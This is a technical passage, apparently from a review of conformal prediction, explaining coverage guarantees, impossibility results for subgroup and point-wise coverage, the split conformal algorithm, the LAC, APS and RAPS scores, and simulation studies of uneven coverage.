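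A parametric model goes further by assuming that the same few unknown numbers relate the outcome to the input everywhere. Tibshirani and colleagues use the example of ordinary linear regression, which assumes that the outcome is a linear function of d features plus normally distributed noise of constant variance. Every training example therefore helps estimate the same coefficients. The standard prediction interval at x is the fitted value plus or minus a multiple of an estimated standard error, which depends on x. The prediction error divided by this standard error has the same known distribution at every input, so coverage is exactly 1 − α everywhere, even far from the training data. If the true relation is curved, the guarantee fails, and coverage can be poor where the fitted line is far from the curve.

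### Coverage for every large subgroup

Instead of assuming more, one can promise less. Barber and colleagues consider a promise about groups of inputs:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α for every group G with P(X ∈ G) ≥ δ.

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients would receive 95% coverage, whatever its members have in common. If patients under 25 make up a tenth of the total, for instance, a method could not give useless predictions for all of them. Setting δ to 1 gives average coverage, and letting it shrink to zero gives point-wise coverage.

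A crude way to guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of patients is to use any method with average coverage of 1 − αδ. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, that average is 99.5%, so the method misses the true outcome for 0.5% of patients. Even if all of these misses fall in one group that makes up a tenth of patients, its error rate is 0.005/0.1 = 5%. In general, the error rate within a group of share at least δ is at most αδ/δ = α. This approach enlarges the prediction sets for everyone, regardless of which patients are hard to predict.

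Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better when inputs are continuous. Their result concerns numerical outcomes. Let L(1 − t) be the shortest average interval length that gives average coverage of 1 − t to someone who knows the true distribution. Any method that keeps the subgroup promise for all distributions has an expected length of at least

min over c from 0 to 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

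At c = 1 this is L(1 − αδ), the length of the best interval with 99.5% average coverage. Smaller values of c correspond to methods that use even longer intervals but sometimes return the empty set at random. A conformal method with a good model can come close to the bound, which leaves little room for improvement.

How much this enlarges the prediction sets depends on the tails of the distribution. The increase can be moderate, although Barber and colleagues describe the resulting intervals as extremely wide. With normally distributed errors, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side and a 99.5% interval extends 2.81, which makes it 43% longer. Covering groups as small as 1% of patients requires 3.48 standard deviations on each side, which makes the interval 78% longer than the 95% interval. Many users would accept these increases. The sets grow much more when rare outcomes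 lie far from common ones, or when the last half per cent of probability is spread over hundreds of labels.

The main step of the proof also applies to classification. A method that satisfies the subgroup guarantee must reach the target coverage on any collection of input–label pairs with total probability at least δ, not only on groups of inputs. Suppose that three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at every input, the target is 90%, and δ = 0.1. The oracle set contains the first two labels. But the third label is true in a tenth of cases, so the method must cover 90% of those cases. The same holds for the other two labels. Each label must therefore be in the set with probability at least 0.9, which makes the average size at least 2.7 instead of 2. Returning all three labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise meets the guarantee with the same average size of 2.7.

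A guarantee for groups of inputs leads to one for labels, again because of a distribution that the data cannot rule out. Suppose we draw a billion examples from the true distribution and treat this list as the entire population. No input appears twice, so each input in the list has one certain label, and the inputs with the third label form a subgroup. The guarantee applies to this population and therefore to this subgroup. If we then draw 1,000 training examples and a test example at random from the list, the chance of any repeat is about one in 2,000. Without a repeat, these examples look exactly like draws from the original distribution.

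A guarantee for most inputs is no easier to achieve. Suppose that a method guaranteed 95% coverage at all but 1% of inputs, for any distribution. The exceptions could make up at most a tenth of any subgroup containing 10% of inputs, so the subgroup's coverage would be at least 85%. The method would therefore satisfy a slightly weaker form of the subgroup guarantee, and the same lower bound would apply with different values of α and δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the two guarantees as essentially equivalent.

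The difficulty comes from demanding coverage for every possible group, including groups that nobody could describe. If the user fixes a short list of groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, a separate threshold for each group is enough to guarantee coverage. Large but structured families, such as all groups of patients within some distance of a given patient, fall between these extremes.

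Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a family by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every subset. Balls in a space of d features have VC dimension d + 1. They show that balls allow no improvement on the crude solution if d + 1 is at least 2n + 2, under a slightly stronger version of the promise that must hold for all exchangeable data. Images with 3,072 features meet this condition with up to 1,535 examples. They also give a method whose intervals are nearly as short as the best of their kind when the VC dimension is well below δn/(log n)². For the same images and δ = 0.1, this requires n to be well above eight million, ignoring an unspecified constant. With two features, the VC dimension is only 3, and tens of thousands of examples should be plenty.

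### Limiting how much coverage varies

Another approach is to limit how unevenly the errors fall across inputs. Write a(x) for the chance that the set misses the true label at x. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, consider the condition

(E[a(X)^k])^(1/k) ≤ α.

For k = 1 this condition is average coverage, and as k goes to infinity it becomes point-wise coverage. Larger values of k give more weight to inputs with high error rates. With 90% average coverage, the left-hand side is 0.1 for k = 1 however the errors are distributed. For k = 2 it is also 0.1 if the errors are spread evenly, but about 0.32 if they all fall on the same tenth of inputs. The condition with k = 2 is weaker than point-wise coverage, since at α = 0.1 it would allow zero coverage at 1% of inputs.

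Even k = 2 is hard to guarantee. The square of a(x) is the chance that two independent labels at the same input both fall outside the set, but ordinary data contain only one label per input. Lee and Ren point to earlier work that controls this quantity when each input comes with several outcomes, for example if a clinic measured the same patient repeatedly.

For ordinary data, the method replaces the error rate at x with its average over a neighbourhood, such as all inputs within a fixed distance of a randomly chosen centre. Two examples from the same neighbourhood can then stand in for two labels at the same input. For k = 2, the method divides the calibration examples into pairs and draws a random neighbourhood for each pair. Among pairs that fall inside their neighbourhoods, it computes the share whose prediction sets miss both labels. It then chooses the smallest threshold at which this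 share, plus a small correction, is at most α². The guarantee holds for finite samples and any distribution, although it uses an estimate of how common each neighbourhood is.

At α = 0.1 and k = 2, the chance that a random neighbourhood has an error rate of 20% or more is at most (0.1/0.2)² = 25%. For k = 3, it is at most 12.5%. The average guarantee alone only limits this chance to 50%. The tighter bounds limit how unevenly errors can be spread across neighbourhoods, but coverage can still be poor at single inputs in a neighbourhood with good average coverage. With many features, a neighbourhood must be wide to contain two examples, so the patients in it may have little in common.

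### Is point-wise coverage the right aim?

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, argue that point-wise coverage is a poor aim when the input nearly determines the label. If a photograph shows a fox squirrel beyond doubt, the true probability of that label is 1, so any given set covers this input either always or never. If every photograph is like this, a trained classifier whose sets have at least 90% coverage at each input must in fact have 100% coverage at each one. If coverage must be exactly 90%, even a perfect classifier would have to return the empty set for one photograph in ten, chosen at random.

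They propose to require coverage among inputs with sets of similar size instead:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | |C(X)| = m) ≥ 1 − α for every size m.

Point-wise coverage implies the same coverage among inputs whose prediction sets have the same size. We can check this on test data because many inputs share each common size. This is hard to achieve in practice. In one ImageNet experiment with a target of 90%, a conformal method covered 88% of images whose sets had at most one label and 97% of those whose sets had more than 100.

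The argument shows that point-wise coverage is unattainable for such data, but not that users would be wrong to want it. Coverage by set size can also miss the kind of failure that worries Barber and colleagues. Suppose that a patient's record fully determines the diagnosis and that a classifier always returns one label. It is wrong for everyone under 25, who make up 10% of patients, and right for everyone else. Average coverage is 90%, and so is coverage among sets of size one, the only size that occurs. The classifier therefore meets the proposed condition exactly, even though it misdiagnoses every patient under 25. These errors are also harder to excuse than errors on ambiguous records, because the patients' records contained the information needed to avoid them.

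Subgroup coverage therefore remains a sensible aim even where point-wise coverage does not. Barber and colleagues suggest that a patient wants predictions to be accurate for similar patients and doesn't care about arbitrary groups of dissimilar ones. Someone must decide which similarities matter, since this cannot be determined from the data alone.

The case against point-wise coverage is also weaker when the input does not determine the label. A set can then have exactly 90% coverage for a single person, so the target makes sense even without a perfect classifier. This applies to forecasts of rearrest and many medical prognoses, but not to most clear photographs.

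## What conformal prediction guarantees, and how

Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage for any classifier and any data distribution, from a finite number of examples. The impossibility results for single inputs and arbitrary subgroups do not apply to average coverage. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, divides the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set.

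### The split conformal algorithm

The method needs a score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly label y fits input x according to the classifier. A simple choice is one minus the predicted probability, 1 − q(y|x). With n calibration examples and a target error α, the steps are:

1. Train the classifier on the training set and fix the score.
2. For each calibration example, compute the score of its true label, S_i = s(X_i, Y_i).
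3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold t̂, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, set the threshold to infinity.
4. For a new input x, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold, C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ t̂ }.

Suppose there are nine calibration examples, and the classifier gave their true labels probabilities of 0.97, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.45, 0.28 and 0.06. The scores are then 0.03, 0.08 and so on up to 0.94. At a target of 80%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.72. Each prediction set therefore contains every label with a predicted probability of at least 0.28. For a new input with predicted probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the set contains the first two labels.

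The formula for k uses n + 1 instead of n because the threshold comes from the calibration examples and so fits them slightly better than new ones. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the rule as choosing the smallest threshold that covers at least (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) of the calibration set. With 50 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold must cover 46 of them, or 92%. If it covered only 45, the average coverage on new inputs would be 45/51, or about 88%.

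We can also build the same set one label at a time. For each candidate label y, we count the calibration scores at or above s(x, y), add one and divide by n + 1 to get a p-value. We keep the labels whose p-value is above α. In the example, the three labels have p-values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so with α = 0.2 we leave out the last one. A p-value of 0.3 means that two of the nine calibration examples fitted their true labels at least as badly as the new input fits the candidate label; it is not an estimate of that label's probability.

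### The proof of average coverage

Let S_(n+1) be the score of the new example's true label. The prediction set contains that label exactly when S_(n+1) ≤ t̂, so we only need to find the probability that this inequality holds.

Assume for now that no two scores are equal. The new score is then at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when fewer than k calibration scores are below it, which means that its rank among all n + 1 scores is at most k.

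The next step is the one that uses exchangeability. If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It follows that

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1).

Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this gives

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%, k is 901 and the average coverage is 901/1,001, or 90.01%.

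If some scores are equal, we can order them at random, which makes the new score's rank uniform again. The set contains the true label whenever that rank is at most k, and also when the rank is higher but the new score equals the threshold. Ties can therefore only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds but the upper bound may not. To restore the upper bound, a method can decide at random whether to include labels whose scores equal the threshold.

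The proof needs exchangeable scores, but the usual assumption is that the data are exchangeable. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) shows that the second implies the first by shuffling only the calibration and test examples. The training data stay in place, so the trained classifier doesn't change, and the scores are exchangeable whenever the examples are.

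This argument fails if the classifier was trained on the calibration set. Suppose a network has memorised the calibration examples and gives each of their true labels a probability of 1. All the calibration scores are then zero, and so is the threshold. A new input's true label enters the prediction set only if the network gives it a probability of 1, so coverage can be far below the target.

The examples need not be independent. If a hospital draws its calibration patients and its next test patient at random from a fixed register, without replacement, the draws are exchangeable even though each one affects which patients remain. Exchangeability fails when the test inputs come from a different population, such as another hospital's patients.

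Holding out a calibration set leaves fewer examples for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this by using every example for both training and calibration, but it has to retrain the classifier for every candidate label of every new input. With 1,000 classes, that is 1,000 training runs per photograph. Cross-validation is a compromise in which each example is scored by a classifier trained without it. Romano and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this approach, with coverage of roughly 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α. For a 90% target, the guaranteed coverage is only about 80%, although coverage in their experiments was typically 90% or more.

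### What happens with a bad classifier

The proof assumes nothing about the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. The method uses them only to compute the score, and the guarantee holds for any score function that does not depend on the calibration data. The guarantee is therefore the same for an excellent network, an overconfident one and one with random weights.

The coverage guarantee does not ensure that the sets are useful. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) considers scores that are pure random noise. The set is then a random sample of the labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage on average. With 1,000 classes and a target of 90%, it contains about 900 labels, as many as the trivial method that ignores the input.

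A classifier can also be systematically wrong. Suppose the true probabilities of three labels are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at every input, and the classifier predicts them in reverse order, as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With the score 1 − q, the method admits the third label first, then the second and then the first. The third and second labels together include the true label only 40% of the time, so at a target of 90% the set must contain all three, while a good classifier would need only two.

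### Three scores: LAC, APS and RAPS

The guarantee holds for any score, so users can choose one based on how small its sets are or how evenly it spreads coverage. Three scores are common in classification.

**LAC**, short for "least ambiguous classifier" and also known as THR, uses the score from the examples above:

s(x, y) = 1 − q(y|x).

The prediction set contains every label with q(y|x) ≥ 1 − t̂. This is the threshold set from Sadinle and colleagues' theorem, except that it uses predicted probabilities instead of the true ones and takes its cut-off from the calibration set.

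**APS**, or adaptive prediction sets, comes from Romano and colleagues and imitates the oracle set. Let ρ(x, y) be the total predicted probability of all labels that the classifier ranks above y, and let u be a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each input. The score is

s(x, y) = ρ(x, y) + u × q(y|x).

With u = 1, this is the running total of predicted probabilities up to and including y. The plug-in set stops when the total reaches 1 − α, whereas APS uses the calibration set to find where to stop. For example, if the target is 90% coverage and sets that stop at 93% cover 90% of the calibration examples, the threshold is 93%.

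**RAPS**, or regularised adaptive prediction sets, adds a penalty for labels far down the list:

s(x, y) = ρ(x, y) + u × q(y|x) + λ × max(0, r(x, y) − k_reg).

Here r(x, y) is the rank of label y at input x, and the user chooses λ and k_reg. With k_reg = 5 and λ = 0.01, the sixth label has 0.01 added to its score and the tenth has 0.05. Angelopoulos and colleagues designed the penalty for image classifiers with many classes, where the order of the least probable labels is largely random. If more than a tenth of the true labels rank far down the list, APS needs very large sets to reach 90% coverage. The penalty keeps most of these low-ranked labels out of the sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that, with λ = 1 and a small enough k_reg, a RAPS set never contains more labels than the shortest fixed-length list that reaches the target coverage on the calibration set.

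To see what each score is designed to do, suppose that the predicted probabilities are exactly right and the calibration set is very large. Take the earlier mixture, in which four in five inputs are easy, with probabilities 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, and the rest are hard, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The target coverage is 90% and k_reg is 1.

| Score | Coverage, easy inputs | Coverage, hard inputs | Average coverage | Average size |
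|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 99% | 60% | 91.2% | 1.00 |
| APS | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.13 |
| RAPS, λ = 0.05 | 91% | 86% | 90% | 1.11 |
| RAPS, λ = 1 | 97.5% | 60% | 90% | 0.99 |

LAC reproduces the threshold set, whereas APS gives 90% coverage for both kinds of input, because the true label's APS score has the same distribution at every input when q equals p. At a hard input, the score falls between 0 and 0.6 with probability 0.6, between 0.6 and 0.9 with probability 0.3, and between 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. It is evenly spread within each range, so it is uniform between 0 and 1. The same is true at an easy input, so a single threshold of 0.9 works for both.

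To achieve this even coverage, APS sometimes returns an empty set, as the randomised oracle does, here for about 9% of easy inputs. Many users would rather fix u at 1 to avoid the randomness, but coverage can then become uneven. If the hard inputs had probabilities 0.6, 0.395 and 0.005, the threshold would be 0.99 and the running total at the second label would be 0.995, so the set would contain only the first label. Coverage on hard inputs would then be 60%, even with perfect probabilities.

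RAPS lies between the other two. A light penalty changes APS only slightly, while a heavy one makes the sets smaller but lowers coverage on hard inputs. With a fixed penalty, coverage can therefore stay uneven even when the probabilities are correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect users to need a smaller penalty as training data increase and the tail probabilities improve.

Predicted probabilities are never exactly right, but the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows how LAC and APS sets behave as the predictions improve. Suppose the calibration set grows and the total variation distance between p and q, averaged over inputs, tends to zero. If the true probabilities also vary continuously enough to rule out ties, the average size of LAC sets approaches the smallest possible for the target average coverage. Under similar conditions, APS sets approach the smallest sets with a given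 point-wise coverage, and the share of inputs with coverage noticeably below that level tends to zero.

In the textbook's unrandomised version of APS, that level is lower than 1 − α. The score leaves out the label's own probability, so each set includes the label that takes the running total past the threshold. Most inputs therefore have more coverage than the threshold requires. This excess counts towards the average, so a threshold below 1 − α is enough to reach average coverage of 1 − α.

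### What a single threshold can correct

The conformal threshold corrects errors that affect all inputs in the same way, whether they make the plug-in sets too small or too large. The classifier in the earlier example gave an image's ten possible labels a total probability of only 0.8, so the plug-in set at a target of 90% contained 510 labels. If the ten possible labels are equally likely and the classifier gives each of them 0.08, the APS scores of the true labels are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and 90% of them are below 0.72. With that threshold, the set contains nine labels and has 90% coverage at every input, although the classifier's probabilities are still wrong.

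One threshold cannot correct errors that differ between inputs. The discussion of calibrated models used two equally common kinds of input, with true probabilities of (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.16, 0.04). If an overconfident model predicts (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) for both, the plug-in set at a 95% target contains only label 1 and covers the true label 90% of the time on average.

We now apply conformal prediction with LAC and a large calibration set. Label 1 has a score of 0.04, label 2 has 0.97 and label 3 has 0.99. About 90% of the calibration examples have label 1, 8% have label 2 and 2% have label 3. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, which is 0.97, so the method returns {1, 2} for every input. Average coverage rises to 98%, with 100% for the first kind of input and 96% for the second. The average exceeds the 95% target because the scores take only three values, so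 the upper bound for distinct scores does not apply.

At a target of 85%, the threshold is 0.04 and the method returns {1} for every input. Average coverage is 90%, above the target, but coverage for the second kind is only 80%.

| Target | Conformal set (LAC) | First kind | Second kind | Average coverage | Average size | Average size of oracle sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | {1, 2} | 100% | 96% | 98% | 2 | 1.5 |
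| 85% | {1} | 100% | 80% | 90% | 1 | 1.5 |

The oracle would return {1} for the first kind and {1, 2} for the second at both targets. No score that depends only on q can achieve this, because q is the same for both kinds.

APS does not solve the problem either. At a target of 95%, it randomly includes label 2 in 62.5% of cases. Average coverage is then exactly 95%, but it is 100% for the first kind and 90% for the second. Conformal prediction thus guarantees average coverage however poor the probabilities are, but errors in the probabilities lead to larger sets, uneven coverage or both.

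### Coverage with one calibration set

The probability in the guarantee also averages over calibration sets. In practice, a user calibrates once and keeps the threshold, which may be somewhat too high or too low. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the resulting coverage, a result they credit to Vovk.

Suppose that the examples are independent and the scores are continuous. Let F(t) be the chance that a new true label has a score of at most t. For a given threshold t̂, the average coverage over inputs is F(t̂). Applying F to the calibration scores turns them into independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and F(t̂) is the k-th smallest of these. It therefore has a Beta distribution:

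coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%, coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%, and it is below 90% for almost half of all calibration sets. The standard deviation is about three points with 100 examples and 0.3 points with 10,000. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes.

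Measured coverage varies more than this because the test set is also a sample. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test examples, its standard deviation is about 1.3 points, so a reported coverage of 88.5% at a target of 90% doesn't indicate a mistake in the method.

Simple bounds describe the same variation without the Beta distribution. Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* restates an older bound, under which coverage is at least 1 − α − γ with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nγ²). For 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, this guarantees at least 86.1% coverage for 95% of calibration sets. Duchi also proves a bound that takes account of α and raises this figure to 87.2%, while the Beta distribution gives 88.4%. The improvement over the older bound is larger for stricter targets, such as 99%, where the guarantee rises from 95.1% to 97.7%.

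These results require independent examples, whereas the average guarantee requires only exchangeable ones. Suppose a clinic has exactly 1,001 patients, chooses 1,000 of them at random for calibration and makes a prediction for the one left over. The examples are exchangeable, so the average guarantee holds. But each calibration set leaves only one possible test patient, whose true label is either in the prediction set or not. If the patients' scores are all different, coverage given the calibration set is 0% for about 10% of calibration sets and 100% for the rest.

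### How uneven coverage can be

A larger calibration set brings average coverage closer to its target, but it does not limit how the errors are distributed over inputs. Average coverage itself implies a weak limit on that distribution, which Colombo (2026) derives from Markov's inequality in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*.

As before, let a(x) be the chance that the set misses the true label at x. The guarantee says that E[a(X)] ≤ α. For any share δ between 0 and 1, Markov's inequality then gives

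P(a(X) ≥ α/δ) ≤ E[a(X)] / (α/δ) ≤ δ.

The share of inputs with an error rate of α/δ or more is therefore at most δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at most 10% of inputs can have an error rate of 50% or more. A method with 95% average coverage reaches this limit if it misses the true label half the time for 10% of inputs and never misses it for the rest.

The bound holds for any distribution, but it does not contradict the impossibility of point-wise guarantees, because it limits the error rate on all but a share δ of inputs only when δ is larger than α. Otherwise α/δ is at least 1, and any error rate satisfies the bound. A 95% guarantee therefore implies nothing about the 5% of inputs with the highest error rates. For a single calibration set, the actual average error replaces α in the bound. If that error is 6%, one input in ten may have an error rate of 60%.

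Colombo also derives a bound from Cantelli's inequality, which uses the variance V of point-wise coverage across inputs. For at least a share 1 − δ of inputs, coverage is at least

1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ).

If coverage is the same everywhere, V is zero and every input reaches the target. If we don't know V, we have to use its largest possible value, which is α(1 − α) when α is below one half. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the bound is then about 95%, compared with 50% from Markov's inequality. With this value of V, Cantelli's bound is weaker than Markov's for every δ above α, so it helps only if we have evidence that V is small.

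Such evidence is hard to obtain. Colombo estimates V by measuring coverage among each input's nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the estimate was about 0.007 at a target of 95%. If this were the true variance, at least 90% of images would have coverage of 70% or more. But the estimator uses only about eight neighbours per image, so chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.006 even if every image had the same coverage.

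The version of the bound for estimated variances also requires a limit on the error of the coverage estimate at any input. If that limit is one percentage point, the guaranteed coverage for 90% of images falls from 70% to about 46%, which is less than Markov's inequality gives without any estimate. If it is five points, the bound guarantees nothing. Coverage cannot be estimated that precisely from eight neighbours, so the variance is more useful for comparing methods than for guaranteeing coverage.

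### When point-wise coverage approaches the target

Stronger results need assumptions about the data and the score. Min and colleagues divide the error in point-wise coverage into three parts and show what must happen for the whole error to disappear as the amount of data grows.

As training data increase, the score at each input and label must approach some fixed limit. That limit need not be the right score, and even a badly misspecified model can meet this condition.

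The calibration set also has to grow. When all calibration examples count equally, the set's contribution to the error is at most of order √(ln n / n), where n is the number of calibration examples. Up to an unknown constant factor, this is 0.083 for 1,000 examples and 0.011 for 100,000.

Most importantly, coverage of 1 − α at an input x requires a threshold that the true label's score stays below with probability 1 − α at x. Split conformal prediction uses one threshold for all inputs, so point-wise coverage approaches the target everywhere only if the required threshold is the same everywhere. In the two-kinds example with APS and a target of 95%, the required threshold is about 0.91 for the first kind and 0.99 for the second, but the method uses 0.98 for both.

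The proofs also assume independent examples and a score whose distribution at each input has no jumps. LAC fails the second condition because its score at a given input can take only as many values as there are labels. The random number u removes the jumps from the APS score.

One way to make the right threshold the same for every input is to improve the score. APS achieves this when q equals p, as the table with perfect probabilities showed. This requires the classifier to learn the true class probabilities, at least for most inputs. Even if it fails to learn them, the conformal step still guarantees average coverage.

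The alternative is to keep the score and let the threshold vary, for instance by giving more weight to calibration examples near x. If the weights reach out to a distance h in a space of d features, Min and colleagues bound the error at order

1/√(n h^d) + h,

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term grows as the neighbourhood shrinks, and the second grows as it widens. The best choice of h gives an error of order n^(−1/(d+2)). With ten features and a million calibration examples, this is about 0.32, far too large to be useful at a target of 90%.

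A method can also learn the right threshold as a function of the input. This is easier than learning p because it requires one number per input instead of a probability for every label. Min and colleagues bound the average gap between point-wise coverage and the target for one such method, which has d₀ adjustable coefficients. The part of the bound due to limited data is of order (d₀ ln n / n)^(1/3), which does not depend directly on the number of features. With ten coefficients and 100,000 examples, it is about 0.1, again apart from a constant. The other part depends on how closely the best function of the chosen form matches the right threshold, and more examples do not reduce it.

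## Simulations in which the true probabilities are known

The bounds of Min and colleagues contain unknown constants, so a user cannot calculate from them how uneven coverage will be with, say, 1,000 examples. A simulation can measure this unevenness directly. The researcher specifies the true class probabilities, draws inputs and labels from them, and trains a classifier on these data alone. The point-wise coverage of any set that a method returns at x is then the sum of p(y|x) over the labels in the set. This calculation needs no test labels or repeated inputs.

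Point-wise coverage, as usually defined, also averages over the data used to build the prediction sets. In their own simulations, which use numerical outcomes, Min and colleagues draw the test inputs once and repeat the rest of the experiment 50 times. This gives each input 50 prediction sets, and their average coverage estimates the point-wise coverage at that input.

Simulations also let researchers separate two causes of uneven coverage. They can run the same conformal method once with the true probabilities, which are unknown for real data, and once with a trained classifier's estimates. If coverage is already uneven with the true probabilities, the score is the cause. If it is uneven only with the estimates, the classifier's errors are the cause.

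### Worst-slab coverage

With many inputs, it helps to have one number for how uneven coverage is. Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, introduced worst-slab coverage for this purpose. A slab is the region between two parallel planes, or a strip if there are only two features. It contains the inputs x for which a weighted sum of the features, v·x, lies between two values a and b. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a share δ of the inputs:

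min over v, a, b of P(Y ∈ C(X) | a ≤ v·X ≤ b), subject to P(a ≤ v·X ≤ b) ≥ δ.

Nobody can try every direction v, so Cauchois et al. and Romano et al. both draw 1,000 directions at random and search for the worst a and b in each.

Searching for the slab with the lowest measured coverage biases the estimate downward. Suppose coverage is 90% everywhere and δ is 0.1. Among 1,250 test examples, a slab with a tenth of the inputs contains about 125, so its measured coverage has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The lowest of thousands of such measurements will be well below 90% by chance. Romano and colleagues therefore use a quarter of the test examples to find the worst slab and the rest to measure its coverage. With 5,000 test examples, about 375 of those used for measurement fall in the slab, which gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1.5 points.

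Point-wise coverage of 90% implies worst-slab coverage of at least 90%, but the converse is false, as Romano and colleagues point out. For example, a input space with two features could be divided into a fine checkerboard, with 100% coverage on the white squares and 80% on the black ones. Any slab containing a tenth of the inputs would cross about as much white as black, so its coverage would be close to 90%.

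### Ten classes and three sources of probabilities

Romano and colleagues simulated inputs with ten features and ten classes. The first feature is −8 for 80% of inputs and 1 for the rest, and the other nine are independent standard normal variables. Each class j has a vector β_j of ten coefficients, also drawn from the standard normal distribution. The true class probabilities for an input x are the softmax of the logits x·β_j.

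The first feature determines how hard an input usually is to classify. At a given input x, the ten logits are independent normal draws whose standard deviation is the length of x, about 8.5 if the first feature is −8 and 3.2 if it is 1. The largest of ten normal draws exceeds the second largest by 0.54 standard deviations on average. For the larger group, where the first feature is −8, the average gap is 4.6, which makes the most probable label about 100 times as probable as the next. For the smaller group, where it is 1, the average gap is 1.7 and the ratio is about five.

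Romano and colleagues compared APS with a single probability threshold (LAC) and with CQC, a method from Cauchois and colleagues that learns how the threshold should vary with the input. The probabilities came from three sources: the true distribution, a support vector classifier that separates the classes by flat boundaries, and a random forest that averages 1,000 shallow decision trees. In each of 100 repetitions, the methods had 1,000 labelled examples, which split conformal prediction divided equally between training and calibration. The target coverage was 90% and δ was 0.1.

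Every method had 90% average coverage with every source of probabilities, but worst-slab coverage differed. For APS, it was on target at 90% with the true probabilities, almost exactly on target with the support vector classifier and slightly below with the random forest. For LAC and CQC, it was always clearly below 90%, even with the true probabilities. Romano and colleagues show these values only as box plots.

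LAC fails even with the true probabilities, so a better network would not fix the problem. A slab can isolate the smaller group here because the two values of the first feature are nine units apart. If LAC covered 97% of the larger group, for example, an average of 90% would mean covering only 62% of the smaller one. APS avoided this failure, and its sets were only slightly larger than LAC's with both the true and the estimated probabilities.

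This agrees with the earlier result that APS has the same coverage at every input when its probabilities are correct, which *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves for any distribution. That coverage equals the threshold. With 500 calibration examples, the threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so an unlucky calibration set lowers coverage equally at every input.

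### A classifier of the wrong form

In a second simulation, Romano and colleagues used four classes and five features. The first four features take only a few values each, and a decision tree on them determines the class probabilities. The fifth feature is irrelevant. They ran the experiment 100 times with 10,000 labelled examples.

This time the support vector classifier did not learn the probabilities well, even with ten times as much data, because flat boundaries cannot reproduce the tree. The conformal methods based on it had the right average coverage, but their sets were large and their worst-slab coverage was poor. The random forest learned the probabilities well, and APS performed about as well with its estimates as with the true probabilities. LAC and CQC again fell short even with the true probabilities.

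The ranking of the two classifiers thus reversed between the simulations. In the first, the log-odds between any two classes are a linear function of the features, which suits a linear classifier, while the second suits a method built from trees. With APS, even coverage therefore depended on the classifier matching the process that produced the labels. A user with real data doesn't know that process and would see 90% average coverage whether or not the classifier matched it.

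### Seventy per cent easy, thirty per cent hard

Cauchois and colleagues calculated the exact coverage at each input in a simulation with two features and four classes. One class accounts for 70% of the 100,000 examples and the other three for 10% each. The features in class y follow a bell-shaped density f_y, so Bayes' rule gives the true probabilities as

p(y|x) = π_y f_y(x) / (π_0 f_0(x) + … + π_3 f_3(x)),

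where π_y is the share of class y. The common class lies apart from the others, which overlap. At the common class's centre, its probability is 0.998. At the centre of one of the rare classes, the four probabilities are about 0.51, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.05.

At a target of 90%, the single threshold gave almost 100% coverage for about 70% of inputs. Since the average was 90%, coverage for the other 30% must have averaged about 67%. With the probabilities above, for instance, a cut-off of 0.3 keeps only one label at the centre of the rare class, which gives 51% coverage, while the oracle set has three labels. APS and CQC both had more even coverage and covered the rare classes better, with sets of similar size.

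CQC did better here than in the simulations of Romano and colleagues, and the amount of data is a likely reason. CQC sets aside extra examples to learn a threshold function in addition to the classifier. This leaves enough examples for each step when there are 100,000 in total, but few when there are 1,000.

In a second simulation, Cauchois and colleagues let each input have any combination of five labels, which makes 32 possible answers. Hidden variables made the labels depend on each other, but the classifiers saw only two features and predicted each label separately, so their form did not match the true probabilities. The simulation used 200,000 examples and a target coverage of 80%. A method that calibrated the separate predictions directly reached 80% coverage at about 60% of inputs. A method that also modelled how the labels occur together reached it at 75% of inputs. Part of this difference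 may come from the second method's higher average coverage rather than from more even coverage across inputs.

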